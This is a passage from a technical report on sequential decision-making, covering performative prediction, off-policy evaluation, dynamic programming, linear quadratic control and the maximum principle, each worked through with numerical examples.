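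Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same model can be applied to the bank. Suppose applicants come in two equally large groups, X = +1 and X = −1, and the bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + (0.1 + 0.3θ)X, where 0.3 is the strength of the forecast's influence on defaults. If the bank retrains on the data its last model produced, the best new θ is 0.1 + 0.3θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on, approaching the stable value 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. At that value, the bank's forecast for the riskier group matches the group's actual default rate of about 64.3%.

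The performative risk with squared loss is 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.25. This optimal model forecasts a 75% default rate for the riskier group, of whom only 67.5% default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because its more extreme forecasts push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. This objective measures only forecasting error, so a bank that also cared about the harm to people who default because of their interest rate would need a different one.

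Retraining is a feedback loop, with θ as its state and a multiplier of 0.3 per round. Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition under which such a loop converges. Let ε bound how far the data move per unit change in θ, β how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Otherwise retraining may never converge. For example, suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, as when drivers avoid a road because a forecast predicts a jam. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt responses are common because decision makers often act only when a forecast crosses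 a threshold.

A stable model can perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss curves strongly and the model influences the data only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where convergence is guaranteed. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still finds stability a practical goal because it is easier to certify and the main algorithms need only retraining.

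### Populations that respond slowly

In the original framework, the same model always produces the same data, no matter when or how often the bank uses it. Real customers take time to react, so *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) lets the new distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as on the model, and minimises a discounted sum of losses. This is the sequential problem from the start of the report, with the population as the state and the choice of model as the action.

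When customers adjust slowly to the bank's model, retraining takes longer to converge and a short trial underestimates the model's influence. Suppose that in the example the default probability is 1/2 + (0.1 + 0.3z)X, where z is the value of θ to which customers have adjusted, and that z moves a tenth of the way towards the current θ each month. With monthly retraining, z is multiplied by 0.93 and increased by 0.01 each month. The stable value is still 0.143, but the distance to it shrinks by 7% a month instead of 70%, and 42% of it remains after a year. A bank that tried a new model for a month and compared default rates would measure an influence of 0.03, a tenth of the long-run figure, and might reasonably conclude that its forecasts hardly affect defaults.

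Slow responses can also stabilize a loop. If the influence were −1.2, so that high forecasts strongly reduced defaults, and customers responded immediately, the forecasts would swing more widely with each retraining until they hit their limits. If customers instead made half the adjustment each month, the multiplier would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the loop would settle quickly. The old sensor readings in the previous section made a loop unstable, but here the gradual response averages out the swings.

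*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even frameworks with memory and delayed responses assume that the history of deployed models fully determines the environment. It lets the map D change over time as well. A bank that saw default rates rise would have to work out how much of the rise it caused.

### Judging a policy from old records

A bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where the model both limits which outcomes the bank observes and changes the population.

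The problem is fairly easy to correct when there is only one decision. Suppose the clinic chose between two doses by tossing a coin, and now wants to know how a new policy would have done. About half the patients got the dose the new policy would have chosen. The clinic can average the costs of those patients, or it can average over all patients, counting the matching patients' costs twice and the others' as zero, which gives the same result on average.

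Importance weighting extends this to many steps. It is the basic method of off-policy evaluation, which estimates the cost of one policy from data that another policy produced. Let b(u | x) be the probability with which the old policy chose action u in state x, and π(u | x) the probability under the new one. Each recorded run gets the weight

W = [π(u(0) | x(0)) / b(u(0) | x(0))] × … × [π(u(T−1) | x(T−1)) / b(u(T−1) | x(T−1))]

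The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. Let W be the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and W depends only on the action probabilities. Averaging W times the total cost over the old runs therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected total cost, without a model of the dynamics.

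The weighted estimate can have high variance. Suppose there are two actions, the old policy chose between them by a fair coin flip, and the new policy is deterministic. A run of T steps then matches the new policy at every step with probability 2⁻ᵀ. Matching runs get weight 2ᵀ, and all others get weight 0. Of 1,000 patients, about 500 match on the first day, 250 on the first two days, and one on the first ten. For twenty steps, the probability is one in 1,048,576, so even with a million recorded runs there is a 39% chance that none matches, in which case the estimated cost is exactly zero. If only one run matches, the whole estimate depends on that run.

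The mean of W is 1 and the mean of W² is 2ᵀ, so the variance of the weight is 2ᵀ − 1. Suppose the total cost is 1 in every run. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.1, the clinic would need 100 runs for a one-step problem and about 105 million for a twenty-step problem. The number of runs needed roughly doubles with each added step.

The mean of W² is smaller when the two policies are similar. If the old policy took the new policy's action with probability 0.9 at every step, the mean would be 0.9⁻ᵀ, which is about 8 after twenty steps but about 38,000 after a hundred. The clinic can also improve the estimate by weighting the cost at each step by only the ratios up to that step, since a cost cannot depend on later actions. This keeps the weights on early costs small, but the costs near the end of the run are as hard to estimate as before.

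The method also requires knowing b, which must be above zero for any action the new policy might take. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked unwell, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, the weights will be wrong and more data will not correct them. *Sequential Decision-Making Under Stochastic Uncertainty* compares random experimentation to the engineer's practice of feeding white noise into a nonlinear system and recording what comes out. Random actions avoid confounding from unrecorded factors, but they make any particular long sequence of actions rare. When actions are continuous, a past action almost never equals the one a deterministic policy would choose, so the weights exist only if the new policy is random too.

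Importance weighting treats each run as one sample. If the record contains the full state, the clinic can instead reuse the individual steps of each run. Suppose ten bands of blood sugar form an adequate state, and 1,000 patients each receive one of five doses at random on each of thirty days. The record then holds 30,000 transitions, or about 600 for each pair of band and dose if the bands come up equally often. The clinic can estimate the effect of each dose in each band and combine these estimates to judge a thirty-day policy that no patient followed. This method depends on the choice of state. If yesterday's insulin still affects blood sugar and the bands don't capture that effect, the estimate will be biased, however many patients the clinic records.

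## Dynamic programming when the model is known

A clinic that knew exactly how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar would need no records or experiments, but it would still have to find the best policy. With ten bands of blood sugar, five doses and thirty days, a policy assigns a dose to each band on each day, so there are 5³⁰⁰ possible policies, a 210-digit number. Dynamic programming finds the best one with about 15,000 multiplications.

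*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) sets out the method for problems such as replacing factory machines and scheduling patients at a clinic. Bellman named it while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (Rust, 2018), he claimed he chose the name to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics there.

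### The principle of optimality

Bellman argued that the decision maker in a sequential problem only needs to know what to do in the state she has reached, so the obvious method of evaluating every policy and choosing the best computes far more than necessary.

His principle of optimality says that after the first action of an optimal policy, the rest of the policy must be optimal for the problem that starts from the state she is now in. Suppose it were not, and some other way of continuing earned more from that state. She could switch to it on arrival. The rewards she had already collected would stay the same, so her total would rise, and the original policy was not optimal after all. (This covers every state that the policy has some chance of reaching. What it would do elsewhere makes no difference to the total.)

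Wu's (2022) lecture *Dynamic programming* gives an example with five cities, in which a traveller wants the cheapest route from city 2 to city 5. The direct road costs 7, going through city 3 costs 5.5, and the cheapest route, through cities 3 and 4, costs 4.5. Because the cheapest route passes through city 3, the rest of it must be the cheapest route from city 3 to city 5. That part costs 4, while the direct road from city 3 costs 5.

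### Working backwards from the end

The principle makes it possible to solve the last step first. Let V_k(x) be the highest expected total reward that anyone can earn from state x with k steps left. This is the value of the state, with rewards in place of the costs used so far. With no steps left, V₀(x) = 0. For every larger k,

V_k(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + γ × Σ P(x′ | x, u) V_{k−1}(x′) ]

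where r(x, u) is the expected reward for taking action u in state x, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible next states x′. To see that this is right, suppose V_{k−1} is correct. If she starts with action u, she earns r(x, u) now and, by the principle, can do no better afterwards than V_{k−1}(x′). The bracket is therefore the most she can earn by starting with u, and the maximum over u is the most she can earn at all. Since V₀ is correct, so is every later V_k.

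Consider a machine that is either good or worn, with a discount factor of 0.9. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn one earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing costs 2, takes one step and makes the machine good. With one step left, the owner should obviously run the machine whatever its condition, so V₁ is 10 for good and 4 for worn. With two steps left, running a good machine is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 16.3. A worn machine is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 if she runs it and −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 if she repairs it. Continuing in the same way gives:

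| Steps left | Good machine | Worn, run now | Worn, repair now | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −2 | run |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 7 | run |
| 3 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 | repair |
| 4 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 16.7 | repair |
| 5 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 20.5 | repair |

Repairing a worn machine costs the owner 6 now, because she pays 2 instead of earning 4. It also gives her a good machine at the next step instead of a worn one, which is worth 0.9 times the difference between their values. Repair is therefore better when that difference exceeds 6.67. With one step remaining after the repair, the difference is only 6, but with two it is 8.7, and with more it never falls below 8. The best policy therefore depends on the time left as well as the state. She should run a worn machine when one or two steps are left and repair it when three or more are left.

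According to Wu, the number of operations in the whole calculation is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. That holds if each action leads to one known next state. If an action can lead to any of the states, the sum in the bracket multiplies the number of operations by the number of states again.

### When there is no last step

If the machine runs indefinitely, there is no end to start from. But the future then looks the same from a given state at every step, so the value depends on the state alone, and the recursion becomes the Bellman equation:

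V(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + γ × Σ P(x′ | x, u) V(x′) ]

The unknown function V appears on both sides of the equation. Once V is known, the best action in each state is the one that maximises the expression in brackets. This expression is called Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Vernade and colleagues define Q for any fixed policy by replacing V with that policy's value function.

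For the machine, suppose the owner runs it when it is good and repairs it when it is worn. Her values satisfy

V(good) = 10 + 0.45 V(good) + 0.45 V(worn)
V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 V(good)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(good) = 9.1/0.145, or about 62.8, and V(worn) is about 54.5. These values solve the Bellman equation because the other action is worse in each state. Running a worn machine once before repairing it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 54.5 = 53.0, which is less than 54.5, and repairing a good one is worth 54.5, which is less than 62.8. An owner who always runs the machine gets 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 from a worn one and 50.9 from a good one.

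Could the equation have a second solution? It cannot, and the proof takes a few lines. Let T be the operation that takes any function V and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Measure the distance ‖V − W‖ between two functions by their largest difference in any state. If two lists of numbers differ by at most δ in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most δ. The rewards r(x, u) are the same for V and W, so they cancel, and

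|TV(x) − TW(x)| ≤ max over u of γ × Σ P(x′ | x, u) |V(x′) − W(x′)| ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged. Applying T to any two functions therefore shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so T is a contraction. If V and W both solved the equation, T would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would be at most 0.9 times itself, and therefore zero.

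Rust credits this argument to David Blackwell, who published it in 1965. It requires a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards. The system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with cost x² does not meet the second condition because its cost is unbounded. Its solution relies instead on the special form of linear systems with quadratic costs.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

The contraction argument also provides an algorithm, value iteration:

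1. Start from any guess for V, such as zero everywhere.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, and use the results as the new V. This is one sweep.
3. Repeat until a sweep changes no value by more than a chosen δ. The remaining error is then at most γδ/(1 − γ), which is 9δ when γ = 0.9.

Starting from zero values, the sweeps reproduce the machine's table above, because each sweep adds one step to the horizon. A sweep takes about |S|²|A| multiplications, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. It takes 83 sweeps to bring both of the machine's values within 0.01 of the exact ones, although the maximizing actions are already correct in the third sweep. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 1,100 sweeps.

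Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard proposed in 1960, works on the policy directly. It starts from any policy and computes its exact value in every state by solving a set of linear equations, one per state, which takes about |S|³/3 multiplications. It then switches each state to the action with the highest one-step reward plus discounted value under the old policy. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

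Suppose the machine's owner starts with the policy of always running it, which has a value of 50.9 when the machine is not worn and 40 when it is. Repairing a worn machine once and then returning to that policy has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 50.9 = 43.8. This is more than 40, so she switches to repairing the machine when it is worn. The new policy has values of 62.8 and 54.5, and no further change improves it, so the algorithm stops.

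Switching to the new action never makes the policy worse. If using the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good in every state, then using it twice is at least as good as using it once, and so on indefinitely. Since there are finitely many policies and each round improves on the last until no improvement exists, policy iteration ends at an optimal policy. Bellman had already recommended approximating the policy instead of the value, both because of this steady improvement and because the policy is what the decision maker wants.

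Policy iteration usually needs few rounds, but each round takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 states and five actions, a sweep of value iteration takes 5 million multiplications, while evaluating a policy exactly takes about 330 million, roughly the same as 67 sweeps.

### Why this is a computation

These calculations took the probability of wear, 0.5, as given and used no data. The program did no random sampling, so every run gives the same answer.

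Halving the error of a sample average takes four times as much data. With a discount factor of 0.9, seven more sweeps are enough to halve the error of value iteration, and they require only more computation. Exploration is unnecessary because the model already gives the result of every action. A change in the distribution of states can't cause harm either because, unlike cloning an expert's policy, the computation covers every state, including those the best policy never visits.

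Chess is a clear case of a purely computational problem. Its rules determine exactly what each move does, but the game has about 4.5 × 10⁴⁶ positions by the count Rust quotes, far too many to sweep through them all.

Many reinforcement learning methods run sampled versions of dynamic programming algorithms, replacing the sum over next states with observed transitions. In simulations from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat these methods wherever it was feasible.

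### The curse of dimensionality

The machine has two states, but most physical systems have continuous variables. The usual approach for these is to compute the value at points on a grid and interpolate between them, but the grid can require a very large number of points.

Six numbers describe a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions. With 100 grid values for each, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² points, and storing one value per point takes about 8 terabytes. At a billion points a second, a sweep takes 17 minutes. Each extra variable multiplies the work by 100. Adding the drone's orientation and its rates of rotation brings the total to twelve numbers and 10²⁴ points, and one sweep then takes 32 million years.

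The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the computation needed for Bellman's backward recursion grows only linearly. The recursion does need a table over all the states, and the size of that table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

No algorithm can remove this problem in general. Rust cites a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, when states and actions are both continuous, the computing time for the hardest problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. But some classes of problem avoid this exponential growth. Rust proved in 1997 that, when there are finitely many actions, an algorithm using random sampling can bring the expected error below ε in time proportional to at most (d/ε)⁴, where d is the number of state variables. For an error of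 0.1, doubling d from six to twelve multiplies this bound by 16, while a grid with ten values per variable becomes a million times larger.

Some problems also have a formula for the best decision, so no grid is needed. In one of Bellman's examples, a prospector owns two gold mines and one fragile digging machine. Each use of the machine in a mine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left there or breaks the machine for good. The best rule is to divide the expected amount extracted now by the probability of a breakdown, and dig where the ratio is larger. Suppose both mines hold 100 units. In mine A, the machine has a 0.9 probability of extracting a tenth of the gold, so the ratio is 9/0.1 = 90. In mine B, it has a 0.6 probability of extracting half, so the ratio is 30/0.4 = 75. The prospector should start in mine A, although the first dig in B would yield over three times as much on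 average. Bellman warns that the rule fails in more complicated problems, citing a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro.

Another approach is to split the problem into smaller ones. Rust and George Hall studied a steel wholesaler that sells about 9,000 products. Solving for all the products jointly would involve about 18,000 dimensions, but if they don't compete for storage space or money, each can be solved separately as a two-dimensional problem. With 100 grid values per variable, that makes 90 million grid points in total, which is easy to compute.

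Neural networks can represent a value function with far fewer numbers than a grid. Rust argues that this merely exchanges one hard computation for another, since finding good weights for the network is also hard. The worst-case result still holds, but it concerns the hardest problem in a class. Go is evidently not among the hardest problems of its size, since programs play it better than any human even though it has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

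### Where it has improved real decisions

The economist Rust looked for firms and people who make better decisions because of dynamic programming, and in 2018 he could confirm only a few. The best-documented case is a contact lens maker with 87 sales agents, who earned commission on each quarter's sales between a quota and a ceiling. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled how an agent would spread effort over the quarter under such a scheme, and used the model to look for a better one. The company dropped the quotas and ceilings in January 2009, and its revenue rose by 9%, about $12 million a year. There was no control group, but the rise came during a recession, which if anything suggests that 9% underestimates the effect of the change.

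The railway Norfolk Southern uses approximate dynamic programming to decide how many locomotives to own. It has more than 2,000, and a new one costs over $2 million. The developers reported large benefits but gave no figure for profit.

Rental cars come closest to the machine example. Sungjin Cho and Rust studied a Korean company that sold its cars after about 2.7 years. Their solution was to keep the cars roughly twice as long and discount the older ones. The company agreed to test this at four rural locations, which delayed replacement and cut the rental price of cars over two years old by 20%. Average rental revenue there was 12% higher than at six comparison locations, and replacement costs also fell. Ten locations is a small sample, and Rust was reporting on his own research. He lists the case as a potential application because the company had not adopted the method in its regular operations.

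Other applications have been studied but not put into use. In simulations, the steel wholesaler would have earned 12% to 29% more on several products by following the computed purchasing rule. David Romer used dynamic programming to study whether American football teams should kick or try for the remaining yards on fourth down, the last of four attempts to advance the ball. Teams kicked far more often than they would have under his solution, though coaches have since moved towards it.

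The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), by contrast, says that people use the method every day to control aircraft, route shipping, test products and recommend media. This is compatible with Rust's account, because he counted only improvements that he could confirm, and some firms would not discuss their methods. He also agrees that engineers use dynamic programming in areas such as network routing, but he found it missing from the less clear-cut decisions of firms and households.

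Later evidence supports this, though it concerns methods that learn from data. Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language model training are rare and mostly poorly documented. The successful applications involved narrow decisions. Facebook used a learned policy to decide whether to send certain notifications, and YouTube used one to suggest videos for a shortlist that a separate model then ranked.

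Rust considers formulating the problem a bigger obstacle than computing power. Managers often cannot say exactly what they are trying to maximise, and he calls an exact solution to a badly specified problem "the right answer to the wrong question".

### When the premises fail

The recursion assumes that the decision maker knows the state, that rewards add up over time, and that the model is right.

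Suppose the machine's owner cannot see whether it is worn, and learns what it earned only when the accounts close years later. The policy of repairing it when worn is then useless to her. The best she can do is to repair it after every third run, which is worth 56.1 starting from a good machine, instead of 62.8. (Dynamic programming can still find this schedule, if the state is the probability that the machine is good.)

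Rewards do not add up across days if a doctor judges a month of treatment by the patient's worst reading. After a reading of 300 on day 10, a reading of 250 on day 20 does no further harm by this standard. The best dose on day 20 therefore depends on earlier readings as well as the current one, and a recursion over the ten blood sugar bands alone gives wrong doses. Adding the worst band so far to the state fixes this but increases the number of states from ten to 55.

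Rust cites a survey of experiments that found little support for people discounting the future at a constant rate. Suppose the machine's owner multiplies the value of everything after the present step by an extra 0.7. With a worn machine, repairing today is worth −2 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 62.8, or about 37.5. Running it today and repairing it tomorrow is worth 4 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 54.5, or about 38.3. So she runs it today, planning to repair it tomorrow, but tomorrow she faces the same choice and puts the repair off again. If she never notices the pattern, she never repairs the machine. The principle of optimality fails here because the plan that looks best today no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

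How much an error in the model matters depends on which part is wrong. If a good machine wears out with a probability other than 0.5, repairing a worn one is still best as long as the true probability is below 8/9. But if repair works only half the time and otherwise leaves the machine worn, an owner who assumes it always works expects 54.5 from a worn machine and gets 34, which is less than the 40 she would get by never repairing it.

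Rawat measured the effect of estimation error on an engine that resembles this machine, with two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1. With 25 samples of each action in each state, the computed values were off by 0.50 on average, and with 5,000 samples by 0.036. The policy computed from each of the 1,600 fitted models was still correct. In general, the error in value is at most γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in any row of transition probabilities, where R is the largest reward. Here that factor is 90. This bound is of little use with small samples. With 25 samples it allowed an average error of 14, far above the measured 0.50, although no value in the problem can exceed 10.

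A decision maker who is unsure of the model can, in principle, include what she has learned in the state, as Powell does for bandits, and use dynamic programming to find the best trade-off between exploration and exploitation. This is seldom practical. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) considers a two-wave experiment in which the first wave's results guide the design of the second. Backward induction defines the best second wave, but nobody can compute it, because every dataset that the second wave could produce is a state. In practice, as Rust describes, people estimate the model, solve it as though the estimates were exact, and repeat as data arrive. This approach, called certainty equivalence, is generally not optimal because it ignores the value of what the decision maker would learn from an action.

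## Linear systems with quadratic costs

Dynamic programming with continuous states usually needs a table of values too large to store. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, a few numbers replace the table. Engineers call the problem of minimizing cost in such a system, and its solution, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR).

In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with noise of variance 1, we now add a cost of x² + u² at every step. The u² term penalizes acting. Without it, the best action would be −1.2x, which makes the expected next state zero.

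### Deriving the policy

Let V_k(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x with k steps left. Suppose that V_{k−1}(x) = px² + c for some numbers p and c, which is true for k = 1 because V₀ is zero. The Bellman recursion then gives

V_k(x) = min over u of [ x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)² ] + p + c

The separate p comes from the noise, which adds its variance of 1 to the expected square of the next state. The bracket is a parabola in u, and its slope is zero when 2u + 2p(1.2x + u) = 0, so the best action is

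u = −[1.2p/(1 + p)] x

Putting this action back into the recursion gives

V_k(x) = [1 + 1.44p/(1 + p)] x² + p + c

The new value function is again quadratic, so the same argument works for every k. The best action is always a multiple of the state, even though the derivation allowed any action. Each step replaces p with 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p), which is the Riccati recursion for this system.

| Steps left | p | Gain on the next action | Average cost per step if the controller keeps this gain forever |
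|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.600 | 2.125 |
| 3 | 1.911 | 0.759 | 1.957 |
| 4 | 1.945 | 0.788 | 1.9524 |
| no limit | 1.952 | 0.794 | 1.9522 |

With one step left the gain is zero, because an action would cost something and only affect a state that nobody charges for. As the horizon grows, p approaches a number that the recursion leaves unchanged. That number solves p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0, so it is 1.952. (The equation's other root is negative, and the gain it implies would multiply the state by 2.46 at every step.)

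The long-run policy is therefore u = −0.794x, which multiplies the state by 0.406 at each step. The constant c grows by p per step, so the average cost is 1.952. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the variance of the state settles at 1.198 and each unit of variance adds 1 + 0.794² to the average cost. The gain of 0.8 used in earlier sections raises the average cost by less than 0.01%, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. Farther from the minimum, the average cost is 2.45 for a gain of 0.5 and 2.44 for a gain of 1.2.

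With several variables, x and u become vectors and the dynamics become x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), with cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrices Q and R set the prices of deviations and of actions, and ᵀ marks a transpose. The value function is xᵀPx + c, and the same steps give

u = −Kx, where K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

new P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

For the drone with twelve state variables, P is a symmetric matrix with 78 distinct entries, whereas the grid has 10²⁴ points. This reduction depends on the linear model, which for a drone holds only near steady flight.

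Rudolf Kalman published the general solution in 1960. According to *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017), Kalman traced the problem back to about 1943, but the earlier methods worked with frequencies and did not lead to efficient algorithms, especially for systems with several inputs. An article from 1959 contained the right Riccati equation for a single input, in a form that is hard to recognise. Kalman used Bellman's dynamic programming in his work on discrete time, while his main paper on continuous time built on an older theory by Constantin Carathéodory. Engineers on the Apollo moon programme soon applied the results.

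### Why the optimal policy is stable

Without noise, the long-run value function 1.952x² is also a Lyapunov function. At x = 5 it equals 48.8. The policy takes the action −3.97, so this step costs 25 + 15.7 = 40.7, and the state moves to 2.03, where the value is 8.1. The value falls by exactly the cost of the step. Every nonzero state has a positive cost, so the value keeps falling as the state approaches the target.

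Vernade and colleagues present linear-quadratic control as a way around the difficulty of finding Lyapunov functions. Once the engineer chooses Q and R, solving the Riccati equation gives both a policy and a proof that it is stable. Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Optimality*, shows that when every deviation is penalised, the total cost over an infinite horizon is finite only if the gain stabilises the system, so a search for the gain with the lowest cost stays among the stabilising gains.

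This needs two conditions. The first, stabilisability, is that the actions can influence every motion that does not die out by itself. If a second variable grew by a fifth per step and no action affected it, the cost of its deviations would be infinite under every policy. A variable that the actions cannot affect adds only a finite cost if it decays on its own. The second condition, detectability, is that every motion that does not die out by itself eventually affects the cost.

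Detectability fails in the running example if the weight q on x² is exactly zero. Applying no control then has zero cost, so the optimal policy lets the state grow without bound. For any positive q, the long-run gain is above 0.367 and falls towards that value as q shrinks. The regulator stabilizes the state even when q is tiny because the uncontrolled state would eventually grow large enough to make the cost enormous.

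Kalman's original theorem used stronger conditions, controllability and observability, and he regarded these two concepts as the paper's main contribution. A system is controllable if, from any state, some sequence of actions can bring it to zero. A drone's propellers directly change only its velocity, but velocity changes position, so two steps of well-chosen force can bring both to zero.

Discounting future costs too heavily can also make the optimal policy unstable. With discount factor γ, the optimal policy multiplies the state by 1.2/(1 + γp) at each step, which is below 1 only when γ is above about 0.161. At γ = 0.1, the optimal policy lets deviations grow by 7.6% per step because distant costs hardly count.

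### Certainty equivalence

The noise variance appears in c but not in the recursion for p. If the variance rises from 1 to 4, the average cost in the running example rises from 1.95 to 7.81, but the best gain is still 0.794. A planner who replaced every disturbance with its mean of zero would arrive at the same policy. This result is called certainty equivalence, and Herbert Simon proved it in 1956 and Henri Theil extended it in 1957. The term was later also used for acting on an estimated model as if it were exact, but the result here assumes an exact model and doesn't cover the cost of estimation error.

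QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an economics lecture with code, checks the claim on a similar one-variable system. As the standard deviation of the noise increases from 0 to 3, the computed gain stays the same and the cost rises with the variance.

The theorem also covers disturbances that the decision maker can partly predict. She first solves the problem as if she knew the future disturbances, and then replaces them with her best forecasts. If she can forecast only the next disturbance, and her forecast is m, the best action is −0.794x − 0.661m. When she expects a push of 3, she subtracts an extra 1.98 before it arrives, however unsure she is about its exact size. Economists value this method because a change in the pattern of disturbances alters only the forecasting step.

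This works only when the noise is added to the state. If the action's own effect is uncertain, so that u moves the state by u(1 + e), where e is independent noise with mean zero, then larger actions create more noise. The best gain falls to 0.718 when e has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.543 when the standard deviation is 1. A planner that used only the average effect would act too strongly.

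Certainty equivalence also depends on the cost being quadratic. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, the decision maker chooses −1 or +1 and incurs a cost equal to the distance between that choice and a random number. The number is usually −1 but occasionally very large, so its mean is 0. If the large value has a 1% chance, it must be 99, and choosing −1 costs 1 on average while choosing +1 costs 2.96. Replacing the random number with its mean would make the two choices look equally good.

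### The maximum principle

A Riccati equation cannot handle nonlinear dynamics, costs that are not quadratic, or limits on the action. Around 1960, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in the Soviet Union developed the maximum principle, which applies to these problems. It gives conditions that the best trajectory from one starting state must satisfy, without computing a value for every state.

The running example without noise shows where the conditions come from. Let λ(t), the costate, be the amount by which the remaining cost rises per unit increase in x(t), with the later actions held fixed. A small increase in x(t) adds 2x(t) per unit to this step's cost and raises the next state by 1.2 per unit, so

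λ(t) = 2x(t) + 1.2 λ(t+1)

After the last step nothing remains to pay, so λ(T) = 0. A small increase in u(t) adds 2u(t) per unit to this step's cost and raises the next state by 1. At the best plan this sum must be zero:

2u(t) + λ(t+1) = 0

For three steps from x = 5, the solution has states 5, 2.206 and 1.324, and costates λ(1) = 7.588 and λ(2) = 2.647. The actions are therefore −3.794, −1.324 and 0, the same as those from the Riccati recursion. The total cost is 47.8.

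The state equation starts from a known value at the beginning and the costate equation from a known value at the end, and each depends on the other, so neither can be solved first. One way to solve them is to guess the actions and repeatedly improve the guess. If all actions start at zero, the states are 5, 6 and 7.2 and the cost is 112.8. Working backwards gives λ(2) = 14.4, the slope of the cost with respect to the second action, and λ(1) = 29.28, the slope with respect to the first. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each action makes the first action −2.928 and the second −1.44, and the cost falls to 50.1. A few more rounds bring it close to the minimum.

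This procedure is backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training neural networks. A network computes the activity of each layer from that of the layer before, so the layers correspond to time steps, the activity to the state, and the weights to the actions. The backward pass computes the costates. Recht's *Mates of Costate* (2016) traces the method to control theory, where Arthur Bryson proposed it for optimising processes with several stages. *KPFlow* (2025) credits Yann LeCun and colleagues with showing that the control procedure and backpropagation are mathematically equivalent, a connection that *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) dates to the 1980s.

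The correspondence also explains why gradients can explode or vanish in training. In the running example, a costate grows by a factor of 1.2 with each step backward, or 38-fold over twenty steps. In a system that halves deviations at each step, it would shrink to about a millionth of its size over the same twenty steps, and the early actions would receive almost no signal. Deep networks have the same problem with their early layers.

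The maximum principle is stronger than the zero-slope condition. In continuous time, with dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u) and running cost ℓ(x, u), it uses the Hamiltonian

H = ℓ(x, u) + λ f(x, u)

The costate satisfies dλ/dt = −∂H/∂x, and at each moment the best action must minimise H over all permitted actions. (The condition is called the "maximum" principle because of an older sign convention.) *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* (2017) points out that requiring H to have zero slope is a much weaker condition than requiring a minimum when H has several peaks and valleys. The minimum condition also works when the action is limited, even if the minimum lies at the limit, where the slope may not be zero.

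Suppose a cart has to move one metre, from rest to rest, in the shortest time, with acceleration limited to 2 metres per second squared in either direction. The Hamiltonian is linear in the acceleration, so its minimum lies at one of the limits. The best plan is to accelerate fully for the first half metre and brake fully for the second, which takes 1.41 seconds. A Riccati equation cannot produce this switch, because the actions it gives are always proportional to the state.

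A trajectory can meet the conditions without being the best one. A robot passing an obstacle may find one path on the left and one on the right that both satisfy them, though one is longer. The trajectory is also an open-loop plan for one starting state, so a disturbance makes it obsolete. A common remedy, described in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), is to compute a trajectory, approximate the dynamics near it by a linear system, and use the Riccati recursion to find gains that correct deviations from the plan. This works only for small deviations.

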